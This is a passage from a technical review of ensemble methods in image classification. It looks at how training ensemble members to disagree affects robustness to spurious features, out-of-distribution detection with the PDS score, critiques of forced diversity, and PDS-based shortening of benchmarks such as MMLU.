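| DivDis | 35.8 / 40.8 | 36.3 / 41.8 | 40.7 / 42.5 |
| A2D | 36.6 / 44.3 | 37.8 / 45.2 | 39.3 / 45.1 |
| SED | 38.3 / 45.3 | 43.0 / 48.7 | 40.3 / 46.1 |

SED does best when the ensemble averages its predictions, beating a single model by 5.1 points on ImageNet-A and 4.0 on ImageNet-R. In-distribution accuracy hardly changes, at 85.3% against 85.4%. When the ensemble averages its weights instead, SED leads on ImageNet-R but is slightly behind DivDis on ImageNet-A.

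The best single member of an ensemble trained with varied hyperparameters is marginally better than SED's best member on both test sets. This fits poorly with the original motivation that a diverse ensemble is more likely to contain a model relying on better features. SED's best member is only 0.4 points better than a single ordinary model on ImageNet-A. Nearly all of the gain comes from averaging the members, and probably not from one member finding a much better feature.

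The advantage is also small on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures. At the highest corruption level, averaged predictions scored 40.7% with SED, 40.3% with A2D and 40.2% with DivDis, while a single model scored 38.5%. The best member of the ensemble with varied hyperparameters also scored 40.7%.

An ensemble of 50 SED models with averaged predictions reached 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R. Fifty models with varied hyperparameters reached 42.5% and 48.5%, about the same as five SED models. But the 50-model SED ensemble scored lower on in-distribution data, at 83.6% against 85.5% for the ensemble with varied hyperparameters, and was slightly worse on lightly corrupted images.

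### Random pairing as a possible cause of the gain

Rubinstein and colleagues introduced random pairing to save time, but it also seems to affect accuracy. They measured this by varying the number of models compared in each batch. The figures below are for averaged predictions and differ slightly from the main results.

| Models in ensemble | Models compared per batch | Seconds per epoch | ID accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
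|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 53 | 85.3% | 42.4% | 48.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 388 | 85.2% | 41.4% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 423 | 85.2% | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 585 | 85.1% | 37.6% | 44.9% |
| 50 | 2 | 2,189 | 83.7% | 50.1% | 54.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 4,213 | 83.6% | 49.2% | 53.4% |
| 50 | 10 | 7,244 | 83.4% | 48.5% | 53.0% |

When SED compares all five models in every batch, accuracy on ImageNet-A falls to 37.6%, about the same as a single model's 37.9%, even though the penalty on hard examples is still there. One reading of the table is that random pairing, and not disagreement on hard examples alone, drives the improvement on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Rubinstein and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but they remark that random pairing sometimes produces diversity even without the disagreement term.

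That remark is puzzling. As they describe it, the random choice of pair affects only the disagreement term, so it should have no effect once that term is removed. The remark would make sense if each batch updated only the chosen pair, because the members would then learn from different batches. The slides describe the random pair as an unbiased estimate of the sum over all pairs. If it were only that, the two versions should give similar results.

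In another experiment that fits this reading, they replaced the changing weights with a fixed list of 18,002 training pictures on which the pretrained model had low confidence, and kept the random pairing. Accuracy stayed at 42.4% on ImageNet-A and rose slightly on ImageNet-R, from 48.1% to 48.5%. So the way SED weights the hard examples seems to matter little for accuracy.

Results on Waterbirds suggest the opposite. Rubinstein and colleagues trained four-model ensembles and turned off random pairing to exclude its influence. SED's averaged predictions still scored 80.6% on the worst-scoring group, compared with 72.0% for ERM and 78.3% for both A2D and DivDis. DivDis had the best single member, at 87.2% against SED's 83.5%. Waterbirds has a strong spurious feature and some training pictures that contradict it, so disagreement on hard examples should help.

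Random pairing isn't enough by itself either, and the gain seems to depend on the backbone. With ResNet-18 instead of DeiT-3B, SED used random pairs but was no more accurate than a deep ensemble. Both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R, and SED was 0.2 points lower on ID data. The difference between backbones probably isn't due to training only the last layer of the ResNet-18 models, since training only the last layer of DeiT-3B gave nearly the same accuracy as training two.

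No ImageNet experiment directly compares full SED with random pairing where λ is set to zero. The settings may also have suited random pairs better than full comparison, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

Rubinstein and colleagues describe the compute needed to train SED as constant in the number of models, but the table shows that an epoch with random pairs took 41 times as long with 50 models as with 5. The weights αₙ require a prediction from every member, which may explain part of the increase. Random pairing is still much faster than full comparison, which they could not run with 50 models on their hardware.

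### Generated pictures as disagreement data

A developer with no OOD pictures could also generate some. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) did this with diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. Oh co-authored the paper, which appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2025.

The researchers trained each diffusion model on pictures in which all the features varied together, as in the earlier shortcut study. Early in training, the model's output did not resemble the data, and late in training it closely reproduced the combinations it had seen. In between, the model produced recognizable pictures with new combinations, such as a shape in a color that shape never had in the training set. The researchers generated 3,000 pictures per dataset and trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18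 networks to disagree on them, using five disagreement losses. They checked which feature each network relied on most.

| Dataset and dominant feature | No disagreement loss | Disagreement on real OOD pictures | Disagreement on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes (color) | 100% | 84–99% | 89–96% |
| UTKFace (ethnicity) | 100% | 62–94% | 77–98% |
| CelebA (pale skin) | 100% | 86–100% | 91–100% |

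The figures give the share of networks that still relied mainly on the dominant feature, with ranges across the five losses. Generated pictures worked nearly as well as real ones on the shapes but less well on UTKFace. The abstract's claim that the method is sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts is too strong, because most networks kept using them. A few networks that avoid shortcuts may be enough if the developer can find them.

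On the simple shapes, the networks' mean ID accuracy fell from 100% to between 76% and 92%, depending on the loss function. Scimeca and colleagues found that greater diversity generally came with lower accuracy, and that discarding weaker networks recovered some of the lost accuracy. The developer also has to stop training the diffusion model at the right time. SED avoids this step, but the diffusion model's pictures can supply combinations that the training set lacks.

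### The case against forcing diversity

Some researchers doubt that pushing models apart is a good idea at all. Abe, in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity*, a workshop paper from 2022, reported that encouraging diversity during training "almost always yields worse ensembles". A larger study followed. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, start from an identity:

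ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

Diversity here means the amount by which averaging the members' predictions lowers the loss. Increasing it helps only if the members' own losses don't rise by more. Four methods of encouraging diversity, tested across several datasets, improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks scored 71.5% with standard training and 70.2% when diversity was encouraged most strongly.

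They attribute this to large networks already being confident and correct about most pictures. If every member gives the right class a probability near 1, the ensemble can become more diverse only if at least one member lowers that probability. The training methods they tested spread out predictions that would have been correct, as well as the ensemble's mistakes, where diversity would do no harm.

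SED's weights address this problem by concentrating the penalty on examples the ensemble gets wrong. SED mostly avoids the harm with five models, whose ID accuracy barely fell, but not with 50, whose ID accuracy fell by nearly two points. When SED compared all five models in every batch, the penalty brought no benefit on ImageNet-A, much as Abe and colleagues would predict.

Abe and colleagues found the same pattern on OOD data, but they tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new images collected to match the original CIFAR-10. That shift is mild, so the result is weak evidence about spurious features that reverse. Their advice to use stronger networks instead of more diverse ones is harder to dismiss, because Rubinstein and colleagues hold the backbone fixed in their comparisons and don't test whether a better one would have helped more.

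*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, by Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), describes how training an ensemble to minimize the loss of its averaged prediction, instead of each member's own loss, can produce fake diversity. Suppose two models both predict 10. If one shifts to 13 and the other to 7, their average is still 10 and they look diverse, but neither has learned anything new. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues call such canceling shifts "learner collusion." In their regression experiments, removing each model's constant shift typically eliminated about half of the apparent diversity. On ImageNet, five ResNet-18 networks scored 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

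SED largely avoids the cause that Jeffares and colleagues identified, because each member is trained with its own cross-entropy loss. The ensemble's joint loss enters only through the weights αₙ, and stopgrad blocks gradients through them. But the A2D penalty could still reward superficial disagreement, since a model can lower one class's probability without using different features. Jeffares and colleagues tested for dependence between members by removing some of them and measuring how much the error rose. The same test would be useful for the 50-model SED ensemble, whose averaged predictions beat its best member by 11.6 points on ImageNet-A. That gap could simply come from independent errors canceling out, as they should in an ensemble.

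A last objection, raised by Pagliardini and colleagues, is that a bad choice of unlabeled OOD pictures can introduce a new shortcut. If those pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, the second model can keep using the background on the training set and change its answer whenever a picture looks unfamiliar. Benoit and colleagues examined sensitivity to the unlabeled data in a 2024 ICLR paper.

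The ImageNet evidence is mixed on whether the choice of OOD set matters. Rubinstein and colleagues found that A2D had the same accuracy on every test set, to one decimal place, whether the models disagreed on ImageNet-A or on ImageNet-R. This may mean that the penalty had little effect on these ensembles. The choice mattered more for DivDis, whose accuracy on ImageNet-R was 45.2% when the heads disagreed on ImageNet-A but 41.8% when they disagreed on ImageNet-R itself. SED avoids this choice by having models disagree on hard training examples instead of a separate OOD set. It is still unclear whether those are the right examples to use, particularly when the training set contains no exceptions to the spurious pattern.

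## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from disagreement

Disagreement within an ensemble can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. All the members learn from the same labels, so they should mostly agree on pictures like those in the training set. Nothing in training pushes them towards the same answer on an unfamiliar picture, so if they disagree, the picture may well be OOD.

### Missing data and ambiguous pictures

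A model can be unsure for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more relevant data would reduce it. A classifier that has never seen a camel is uncertain about camels in this way. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. A picture may be too dark to show whether an animal is a cow or a horse, and more training pictures would not help. Ambiguous pictures are common in ordinary data, so a detector should not treat them as OOD.

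The two kinds should look different in an ensemble. For the dark picture, well-trained members should all split their probability between cow and horse. For the camel, one member may confidently answer "cow" and another "horse". Rubinstein and colleagues designed PDS to respond to confident disagreement and ignore shared indecision. They compare it with a standard baseline, which averages the members' predictions and takes the highest class probability:

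baseline = maxₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)

PDS = Σₖ maxₘ pₘ(k)

Here pₘ(k) is the probability that member m gives to class k, and M is the number of members. PDS is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability any member gives each class. The paper's formula also divides this sum by the number of classes, but its main reported values omit this step. The division does not change how PDS ranks inputs. A low baseline score or a high PDS suggests an OOD input.

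A made-up example with three models and three classes shows the difference:

| Predictions | Baseline | PDS |
|---|---|---|
| All three give 0.8 to the same class and 0.1 to each of the others | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| All three give one third to every class | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Each gives 0.8 to a different class and 0.1 to each of the others | 0.33 | 2.4 |

The baseline cannot distinguish members that are all uncertain from members that confidently disagree, because with three classes, both can average to one third per class. PDS is 1 whenever the members make identical predictions, even if those predictions are uncertain. If each member assigns all its probability to one class, PDS equals the number of different classes they predict.

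Real pictures are harder to separate. For one of the ImageNet-R pictures with the highest PDS, the models' predictions included "cowboy hat" and "comic book". For another, they included "sea lion" and "otter". Rubinstein and colleagues describe these pictures as ambiguous. SED may encourage disagreement on ambiguous pictures because they are among its hard examples.

### Detection results with five models

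The experiments measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 0.5. The ID images come from the ImageNet validation set. The OOD images come from ImageNet-C, at its mildest and most severe corruption levels, and from two collections whose classes are absent from ImageNet, iNaturalist (nature photographs) and OpenImages.

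| Model and score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, highest probability | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Deep ensemble, baseline | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Varied hyperparameters, baseline | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| SED, baseline | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| Deep ensemble, PDS | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
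| Varied hyperparameters, PDS | 0.643 | 0.849 | 0.926 | 0.889 |
| DivDis, PDS | 0.600 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| A2D, PDS | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED, PDS | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

SED with PDS has the highest AUROC on all four sets. It beats the best baseline score by 0.039 and 0.033 on the two sets of corrupted pictures, 0.008 on iNaturalist and 0.018 on OpenImages. Mild corruption remains hard to detect. An AUROC of 0.681 means the detector misranks nearly a third of random pairs of one ordinary and one corrupted picture.

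PDS works poorly when an ensemble's members are too alike. The five members of the deep ensemble predicted an average of only 1.31 different classes per iNaturalist picture, and the ensemble's AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.592. The SED ensemble used to detect new classes predicted an average of 1.36 different classes per ID picture but 4.68 per iNaturalist picture.

On new classes, A2D and DivDis come within 0.008 of SED when they also use PDS. Their unlabeled training images came from neither new-class test set. Most of the improvement on OpenImages therefore seems to come from combining PDS with some form of disagreement training, and little from SED in particular.

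Rubinstein and colleagues also tried other scores on SED's outputs. Average Energy, which is based on the members' raw class scores, tied with PDS on iNaturalist at 0.977 but reached only 0.908 on OpenImages. The A2D penalty, used as a score, nearly matched PDS on corrupted pictures (0.685 and 0.896, against 0.686 and 0.896 for PDS in that comparison) but not on new classes.

Mutual information did badly, with AUROCs between 0.503 and 0.586. This common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Like PDS, it is lowest when the members are identical and tends to rise as they diverge, so it is hard to see how it could be near chance on an ensemble where PDS reaches 0.977. The scores may come from different ensembles, since the main results list different ID accuracies for SED's baseline and PDS scores.

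The weighting of hard examples seems to matter more for detection than it did for accuracy. Replacing SED's changing weights with a fixed list of low-confidence pictures lowered AUROC from 0.896 to 0.845 on severe corruption and from 0.941 to 0.911 on OpenImages. With the ResNet-18 backbone, SED beat a deep ensemble on all four sets, but by at most 0.016.

### The cost in accuracy

The SED results in the table come from two different ensembles. The one that best detects corruption classifies only 1.0% of ID pictures correctly. The one that best detects new classes gets 82.9% right, compared with 85.4% for a single model.

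The corruption detector is useless as a classifier, with an accuracy of 1.0%. Its five members predicted 5.00 different classes on average even for ID pictures, so at most one of them could usually be right. The members no longer agree on familiar pictures, although that agreement was the original reason for treating disagreement as a warning. The number of predicted classes can't rise any further, so the detector relies on smaller differences in how the members spread their probability. Average PDS rises from 3.98 on ID pictures to 4.16 under mild corruption and 4.46 under severe corruption.

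The new-class detector is usable, but it makes about 25 more mistakes per 1,000 ID images than a single model. A2D with PDS detects new classes almost as well and keeps 85.2% accuracy. If suitable unlabeled OOD images are available, A2D looks like the better choice for classifying images and detecting new classes with one ensemble.

In the paper's main results, the ensemble that improved accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, with 85.3% ID accuracy, is not the one that detects corruption best. But some appendix tables list ID accuracies of about 85% next to SED's best AUROC values, which gives the impression that one ensemble achieved both.

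A developer could keep an ordinary classifier and use the SED ensemble only as a detector. This need not add much computation, because SED's members share a frozen backbone and the classifier could use the same one. But Rubinstein and colleagues report separate ensembles for corruption and new classes, each selected for its detection performance on that kind of shift. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect couldn't choose between them and might have to run both.

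The evidence on ensemble size is inconsistent. Rubinstein and colleagues write that larger ensembles detect mild corruption better, though with only marginal gains beyond five members. Their table of training variations points the other way:

| Models in ensemble | Models compared per batch | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.686 | 0.896 | 0.977 | 0.941 |
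| 5 | 5 | 0.711 | 0.903 | 0.970 | 0.937 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.824 | 0.934 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.597 | 0.828 | 0.945 | 0.896 |

With 50 models, SED detects all four kinds of OOD data worse than a single ordinary model does. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The ensemble detected corruption best when all five models were compared in every batch, but this setting removed the accuracy gain on ImageNet-A. The settings that help an ensemble classify shifted images may therefore differ from those that help it detect the shift.

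### Accuracy and detection in ordinary classifiers

Tension between accuracy and detection also appears in models not trained to disagree. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 design but used different training recipes. More accurate models tended to detect OOD inputs better up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38, but above that accuracy the correlation was −0.082.

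That decline is weak on average, pronounced for some detectors and absent for others, so it is safer to conclude that extra accuracy stops helping. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to techniques such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two pictures. These techniques compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest class scores, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

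Their results also show a weakness of using a single model's highest class probability, the score that the ensemble baseline extends. Its AUROC was 0.907 when the model had classified the ID pictures correctly but 0.677 when it had misclassified them, so the score partly detects mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs. GRAM, a method that uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of 0.897 in both cases. Krumpl and colleagues did not test ensembles trained to disagree, and their main experiments cover only one network design.

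### Whether disagreement measures the right thing

Ensemble disagreement may not measure a lack of data at all. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied this in a simplified model of a neural network:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢφ(ωᵢ, x)

The D features φ have random settings ωᵢ that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights θᵢ. There are more features than training examples, so each model can fit the training data exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model h∞ with infinitely many features. The variance among the members is their mean squared distance from that average, so

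Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. It is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, but not in general. Dern and colleagues found large differences between the two in simulations with more realistic features.

This result applies to regression models that differ only in their random features. A penalty also pushes SED's members apart, so their average may not match a larger model and the proof doesn't carry over. The penalty itself doesn't guarantee that disagreement reflects missing data either. Rubinstein and colleagues call PDS a "conceptually sound" measure of epistemic uncertainty, but acknowledge that it is not yet clear when it outperforms other scores in practice.

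Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*: being unsure which label applies is different from being unsure whether any label applies. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what separates the two, and an airplane may happen to have features that the classifier associates strongly with one of them. In their experiments, several uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 at telling ImageNet pictures with multiple valid labels from pictures of new classes.

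Li and colleagues argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble doesn't solve this. With unlimited ID data, the members would converge on the same model and stop disagreeing, yet OOD inputs would still exist. They illustrate this with a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew. The argument may only partly apply to SED, because SED's penalty keeps pushing the members apart however much data there is. SED is more vulnerable to the problem of ambiguous ID pictures.

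They also see a conflict between OOD generalization and detecting covariate shift. A good classifier should give the same answer for a noisy picture as for a clean one, but then its predictions show little sign of the noise. SED's corruption detector, which has 1.0% accuracy, is at least consistent with this.

One reply is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, as long as it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs among those a system will actually meet. SED's AUROC of 0.977 on iNaturalist is high, but pretraining may explain part of it. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and SED's backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whose thousands of additional classes may include some that count as new in these tests.

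### Disagreement on blurred pictures

A later method suggests that disagreement training need not reduce accuracy much. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) worked with spiking neural networks, which pass information as discrete pulses and can save energy on suitable hardware. They attached several small classification heads to a frozen network and trained them on satellite images, blurring about 30% of the images in each batch. The heads learned to predict the correct labels for the clean images and to disagree on the blurred ones.

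They chose blur because independently trained networks already disagreed on blurred images, while the broad layout of the scene stayed visible. Like SED, the method needs no OOD data, but it does not require the heads to be correct and to disagree on the same image, as SED does. This may be why it preserves accuracy.

Three Spikformer networks with five heads each reached an AUROC of 0.971 on one set of OOD images, compared with 0.948 for an ensemble of five full networks. Their ID accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.30% compared with 98.44%. The same three networks and 15 heads reached an AUROC of 0.951 when trained without the disagreement term, so most of the gain came from that term. These AUROC figures use the averaged-probability baseline, not PDS.

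The gain was much smaller with another network design (0.921 against 0.918). Anumasa and colleagues also tested OOD images whose classes overlapped in meaning with the training classes. When both methods had to accept 95% of ID images, theirs missed slightly more of these OOD images than the five-network ensemble did. Nobody has shown that the approach works as well on ImageNet, where classification is far harder.

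### Using PDS to shorten tests

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-authored by Oh, uses PDS to reduce the computation needed to run benchmarks. A question that every model answers in the same way does little to tell the models apart, so DISCO computes PDS across a collection of existing models and keeps the questions with the highest scores. A second, simpler model then uses a new model's answer probabilities on those questions to predict its score on the full benchmark.

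The authors prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the most informative single question is the one with the greatest Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' predictions. This divergence is the same quantity as the mutual information that performed badly in the SED comparison. PDS bounds the divergence from above and below, and the two worked about equally well for choosing questions. Using PDS this way does not assume that disagreement indicates missing data, so the objections to PDS as an OOD detector do not apply.

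On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions for language models, DISCO kept 100 questions and cut the computation needed to run the test by 99.3%. Its predictions of model accuracy were off by an average of 1.07 percentage points, and the rank correlation between the predicted and true orderings of the models was 0.987. Using accuracy on 100 random questions as the estimate gave an error of 3.45 points and a correlation of 0.916.

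Part of that improvement comes from the prediction step. Random questions with the same kind of predictor already reduced the error to 1.81 points and gave a correlation of 0.933. On ImageNet, 100 pictures chosen by PDS gave an error of 0.63 points and a correlation of 0.969, compared with 0.86 points and 0.944 for random pictures with the same predictor.

DISCO needs many existing models to learn from. The MMLU result used 382 models, and with only three, the rank correlation fell to 0.652. DISCO also requires questions with fixed answer choices, which rules out tasks such as translation and summarization. Its predictions may become less accurate when new models behave differently from the old ones.
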